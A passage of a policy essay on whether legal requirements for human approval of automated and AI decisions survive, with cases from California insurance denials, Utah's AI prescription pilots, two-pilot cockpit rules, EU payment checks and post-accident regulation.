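Britain had already gone further. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected and give them a way to contest the result and reach a human. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Ministers promoted the act as a boost to the economy. The act still defines an automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a person who clicks "approve" without looking should not count as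 meaningfully involved.

The British change replaces a general restriction with a right of appeal. That may be reasonable for someone who knows that software refused them and has time to complain, but an appeal is much less useful to someone who needs a loan urgently.

Much like the original Article 22, China's Personal Information Protection Law lets people refuse decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have a major effect on their rights. China goes further in medicine, where 2022 rules on online healthcare require the treating doctor to write each prescription personally and forbid the use of AI to generate prescriptions automatically. Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly officials enforce these rules. Even so, companies would have trouble citing Chinese competition as a reason to loosen rules on prescriptions.

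### California's rule on insurance denials

Some newer laws require a person to make certain decisions. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on the ground that it isn't medically necessary. Insurers can still let software approve a request.

The law cleverly requires human approval only for denials, so it doesn't slow down approvals. Fast approvals suit both the patient and the insurer, but a denial saves the insurer money at the patient's expense, so a profit-seeking company might deny care too readily. Insurance regulators enforce the requirement against every insurer they supervise, so an insurer that employs careful doctors doesn't lose business to a local rival that uses none. But state insurance law generally doesn't apply to employers that fund their own health plans, and those plans can still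 compete on cost.

A doctor may also sign a denial after almost no review. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. At that speed, 300,000 denials would take 100 hours of work, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each, or about 75 doctors working full time for the two months. California's law also requires insurers to consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, which gives regulators a reason to object to a 1.2-second review if they learn of it.

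Crootof and colleagues call the mistake of relying on the signature alone the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers add a human to make up for something an algorithm does badly, but forget that people behave differently when they work with a machine and that the combination creates its own problems. The human may lack the time, information or practical means to disagree.

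"Humans in the Loop" argues that lawmakers should decide what the person is there to do and then regulate the whole system, including its design, the person's working conditions and the organization around them. It takes its examples of better regulation from railroads, nuclear reactors and medical devices, and criticizes the 2021 draft of the AI Act as a bad example. The final version of Article 14 partly follows the paper's recommendation by requiring developers to give the overseer usable information and controls.

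### Prescriptions without a doctor's approval in Utah

Utah is testing what happens when a state removes an approval requirement. Since January 2026, its residents have been able to renew some prescriptions for $4 through an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic. The chatbot asks about the patient's medical history, checks a national pharmacy database, and either renews the medicine or transfers the patient to a doctor. It covers about 190 drugs for chronic conditions and excludes controlled substances.

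State and federal laws don't technically allow an AI program to handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The waiver comes from a state program that exempts companies from certain rules while they test a technology. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic.

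Doctronic's pilot in Utah was always meant to remove the doctor from prescription renewals, but progress has been slow. In the first phase, a doctor must authorize every renewal. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that this was still the case after seven months, though the company had expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Accounts of the later phases differ. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will first check 10% of cases and then a random sample. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) reports that doctors review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before renewal and the next 1,000 afterward, and that the AI then works alone.

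The AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 renewal requests made by the end of September, according to data from the radio station KUER cited by Nonalgorithmic. This suggests that many patients still needed a person or gave up. The data don't show how many of the completed renewals a doctor had checked first.

Doctronic has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors. In its first five months, for every 100 renewals the AI recommended, the first doctor agreed with 91 and wanted more information about the other nine. A second doctor reviewed those nine and thought about six were fine. The 97% counts a renewal as correct if either doctor accepted it. If the state required 95% agreement before letting the AI work alone, Doctronic would pass only if the second doctor's approvals counted.

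Doctors thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew. A founder said the company could tune the system to approve more. That would please patients and bring in more $4 payments, and it might be medically sound, but every such adjustment makes the remaining safeguards more important.

The chair of the state's medical licensing board told the Associated Press that the board learned of the program from the news (ABC News, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The Utah Medical Board (2026) sent a letter asking the state to suspend the program, arguing that a refill is a medical decision because a doctor has to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was reviewing every refill in the first phase. That was a fair response to concerns about current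 safety, but it did little to defend a program designed to end those reviews.

The state's better argument is that human approval was often cursory. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) points out that doctors covering for a colleague often approve refills from a queue without looking closely at recent test results. Utah pharmacists can already give a patient an emergency refill based on pharmacy records alone. Requiring the AI to obtain a patient's full medical record would hold it to a higher standard than many humans meet, and could exclude some of the 22% of Utah adults who have no regular doctor. The office therefore recommended that Doctronic encourage, but not require, patients to share their records.

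The office admitted that the comparison isn't exact. A pharmacist can talk to the patient face to face, and a missing test result matters most in long-term illness. The office replied that the list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But Nonalgorithmic points out that the list includes a thyroid drug and a heart drug that need blood tests for safe use. It also cites researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, who note that public materials don't show that the AI has access to a patient's laboratory results, and that rules can't escalate a case based on data the system doesn't have.

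The office proposed bringing people back into the process for some riskier drugs. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to see a physician after about 90 days, and the AI would have to refer anyone who reported signs of bleeding. The office also wanted Doctronic to remove terms of service that disclaimed liability for malpractice and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. Having to pay for its mistakes would give the company a reason to keep doctors involved where they prevent enough mistakes to justify the expense.

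Utah has since gone beyond renewals. In October 2026 the company Nolla Health announced a pilot in which AI writes first prescriptions for acne, as ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) reports. Its three stages remove human approval step by step:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
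| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews each case afterward, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every side effect or referral |

To advance, Nolla needs the state's written approval, 95% agreement with doctors and no serious adverse events. These conditions are stricter than any a coding agent had to meet before it stopped asking for approval, but they can't rule out rare harm. If 500 patients have no serious reaction, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 170. That rate is probably acceptable for most acne treatments, but would not be for a drug that can kill.

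The pressure in Utah comes less from rival chatbots than from doctor shortages and competition among states. One of Doctronic's founders said that the company chose Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox". The company has also talked to regulators in Arizona, and Texas and Wyoming have similar programs. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, counts four such pilots in Utah alone. Other states have instead passed laws to ensure that only humans hold medical licenses, according to Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals*. A company can start where the rules are loosest and use its results there to persuade other states. This is a sensible way to change a law if the results are good, but states may follow to avoid falling behind even if the results are merely favorable to the company.

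### Why airliners still have two pilots

Airlines have faced pressure to remove people from the cockpit for decades. Many large jets once carried a third crew member, the flight engineer, who managed the engines and other systems. As automation took over that work, manufacturers designed jets for two pilots. Pilots' unions objected, but in 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly the new jets safely, and the flight engineer's job gradually disappeared.

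Airliners still have a second pilot, even though airlines would save on salaries by dropping one and manufacturers could sell them the aircraft to do it. In the United States, federal rules require at least two pilots on every scheduled airline flight in a large jet, and the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline that disobeys. Airbus and Cathay Pacific have worked on a less drastic change than removing the second pilot, in which one pilot would rest during the long middle part of a flight while the other flew alone.

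In Europe, supporters of that idea had to show that a lone pilot would be as safe as two. A 2025 study for the EU's aviation safety agency concluded that they could not show this with current cockpits. The remaining pilot might fall asleep, become ill or make a mistake with nobody else there to notice it. By contrast, a company that wants to remove approval prompts from a coding agent doesn't have to prove anything to a regulator first.

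The two-pilot rule also puts airlines at little competitive disadvantage. The second pilot doesn't slow the aircraft down. If that pilot costs $300 an hour and the jet carries 150 passengers, the cost is $2 an hour per passenger, and rival airlines have the same expense. Pilots' unions have an interest in keeping the rule, and many passengers would be uneasy without it.

The second pilot's job is different from approving an agent's commands. The pilot flies part of the time, trains for emergencies and risks dying in a crash. The job therefore avoids much of the skill loss that Mitchell and colleagues fear in supervisors when a machine does the work. Designing a similar job for the people who supervise AI agents would cost far more than adding an approval button.

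### How payment checks survived by making exceptions

Since 2019, EU law has required banks to check a customer's identity in two ways for most electronic payments, such as with a password and then a confirmation on a phone. For an online purchase, the confirmation must be tied to a specific amount and payee. National financial regulators enforce these rules. Online shops would gain from dropping the extra step, since some customers give up at it.

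Shops and banks weren't ready for the requirement, and regulators put off enforcement for online card payments until the end of 2020. They did then enforce it, so a delay doesn't always end a rule. Article 14 has also been delayed, and it too could still be enforced.

Liability helps keep the payment rule in place. If a bank doesn't ask for the check and a thief uses the card, the bank generally has to refund the customer. If the shop or its payment provider refused the check, it has to cover the loss. The companies best able to skip the check therefore pay when skipping it leads to fraud, unlike the AI developers in the reciprocity model.

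The rule also has many exemptions. Banks can skip the check for small payments, for regular payments of the same amount and for payees the customer has marked as trusted. They can also skip it for larger payments that look safe, but only if their fraud rate is low enough:

| Largest card payment without a check | Fraud rate the provider must stay within |
|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% |
| €250 | 0.06% |
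| €500 | 0.01% |

Exemptions eroded the submarine rules, but a provider can lose these exemptions. If its fraud rate rises too far, it has to require the check again. AI agents could be exempted on similar terms. A company might let its agent make purchases up to a certain amount without human approval while the agent's error rate stayed low, and the approval requirement would return automatically if errors increased. Someone would have to measure the errors honestly, which is easier with fraud because customers complain about stolen money.

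The checks appear to work. European regulators reported in 2024 that fraud on card payments was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the checks may not apply. Other risks of paying abroad probably explain part of the difference.

AI agents make the rule harder to apply. Suppose a customer tells an agent to buy the cheapest good headphones under €150 and then goes to bed. When the customer approves the purchase, nobody knows the exact price or the shop. The agent could wait until morning for confirmation, but it might miss the offer.

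Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, handles this with two kinds of signed permission. A customer who is present signs the final basket (per-action approval), while one who is away signs instructions beforehand, such as a price limit (plan approval). The second kind gives the bank a record of what the customer wanted, but it doesn't tie the approval to a known shop and an exact sum, which the European rule normally requires. Regulators could create a further exemption that accepts a price limit and a list of trusted shops instead. This might be harmless if customers could get their money back when the agent bought the wrong thing.

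### Whether accidents bring rules back

People who expect confirmation rules to erode sometimes hope that a disaster would restore them. Disasters can do this quickly. In July 2013, the only crew member of an oil train parked it for the night and left it unattended. It rolled into the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic and killed 47 people. Within three weeks, the Canadian government required at least two people on trains carrying dangerous goods in tank cars. It did so before anyone knew whether a second crew member would have prevented the accident, and investigators later could not determine this.

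Regulators and companies can also drop such rules quickly. In March 2015 a Germanwings copilot locked the captain out of the cockpit and crashed the aircraft into the Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. Three days later the EU's aviation safety agency recommended that airlines always keep two people in the cockpit, with a flight attendant stepping in whenever a pilot left. In 2016 the agency let airlines decide based on a risk assessment, and in 2017 Lufthansa and other German airlines dropped the practice. It was a recommendation rather than a law, and airlines thought it created its own security risks because the cockpit door stayed open longer. The older requirement for two pilots remained in force.

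An accident is most likely to restore human approval if the public can see the harm and easily imagine a person stopping it. An agent that deletes a company's database may lead only to a private apology and a refund. Thousands of slightly wrong prescriptions might not look like an accident at all. Even a very public failure can lead to a different remedy. After the crash of 2010, regulators chose automatic pauses and limits for securities trading.

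CBS News reported in October 2026 that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and was reportedly asking about safety incidents and safeguards. According to Axios, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

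The FTC is relying on its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it didn't have to wait for Congress to pass a law on AI. If a company advertises that a person approves every payment and nobody does, the FTC can call the claim deceptive. But a company can avoid that charge by no longer advertising human approval. To require human approval from a company that never promised it, the agency would probably have to argue that leaving people out was unfair. That means showing substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid and that benefits such as faster, cheaper service didn't outweigh.

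An investigation can also end in a settlement that binds only the company involved. FTC settlements often last 20 years, and one that required human approval could leave that company slower than its rivals. Those rivals might become more careful for fear of being investigated next, or they might advertise their speed.
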